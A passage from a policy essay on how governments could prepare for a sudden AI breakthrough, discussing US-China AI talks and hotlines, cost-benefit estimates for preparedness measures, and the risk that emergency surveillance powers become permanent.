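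Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A treaty takes years, and work on one has therefore not started.

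A hotline can also fail when the two sides need it most. Beijing suspended one with Washington in August 2022 after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication in early November 2026.

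### Is it worth preparing for something that may never happen?

Preparation costs money every year, and the breakthrough may never come. If a measure costs $100 million a year and the chance of a breakthrough is 1% a year, the measure pays for itself only if it prevents at least $10 billion of harm, on average, when the breakthrough happens. If it has only a one in ten chance of working, the harm at stake must be at least $100 billion. Transformative AI could plausibly do that much damage, but that doesn't justify buying every measure. Barnett says his recommendations would impose "relatively small costs today" but gives no figure.

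Surveillance powers are a more serious worry, because governments tend to keep them. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks and set many of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. The NSA used one that had not been made permanent to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015.

Barnett's argument about invisible points of no return doesn't settle how much governments should do, because they could justify almost any restriction at any time by saying that a threshold might be near. The argument is more persuasive for steps that governments can easily undo.

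Open preparation might also encourage people to look for the method. In the earlier example, a laboratory could spend $10 million on a test that would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. If a new law raised the laboratory's estimate of the chance of success from 2% to 3%, the expected return would be $9 million, which is still too low to justify the test. At 4%, the expected return would be $12 million and the test would be worthwhile. But investors are already spending heavily on alternatives to today's models, and they would learn little from a law that covers any sudden gain in efficiency, although naming a promising technique would be much more dangerous.

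Several useful steps are cheap, reversible and require no surveillance, which is the best reply to these objections. Governments could name an office to receive reports of discoveries, remove the size limits from whistleblower protection, and agree with China that a discovery counts as an incident. They could also draft, but not pass, an emergency law with an expiry date. Expiry dates don't always hold, as the PATRIOT Act showed, but most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years. Officials could rehearse their response to a company that plans to publish a discovery within days. An office of 30 people might cost $10 million a year. If the chance of a discovery were 1% a year, the office would be worthwhile if it prevented $1 billion of harm when one occurred.

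Monitoring thousands of researchers or inspecting private computers is expensive, intrusive and hard to dismantle, so the case for building these systems in advance is much weaker. The case for chip monitoring falls in between. It takes too long to develop after a discovery, but governments can pay for the research now and decide later whether to install it.
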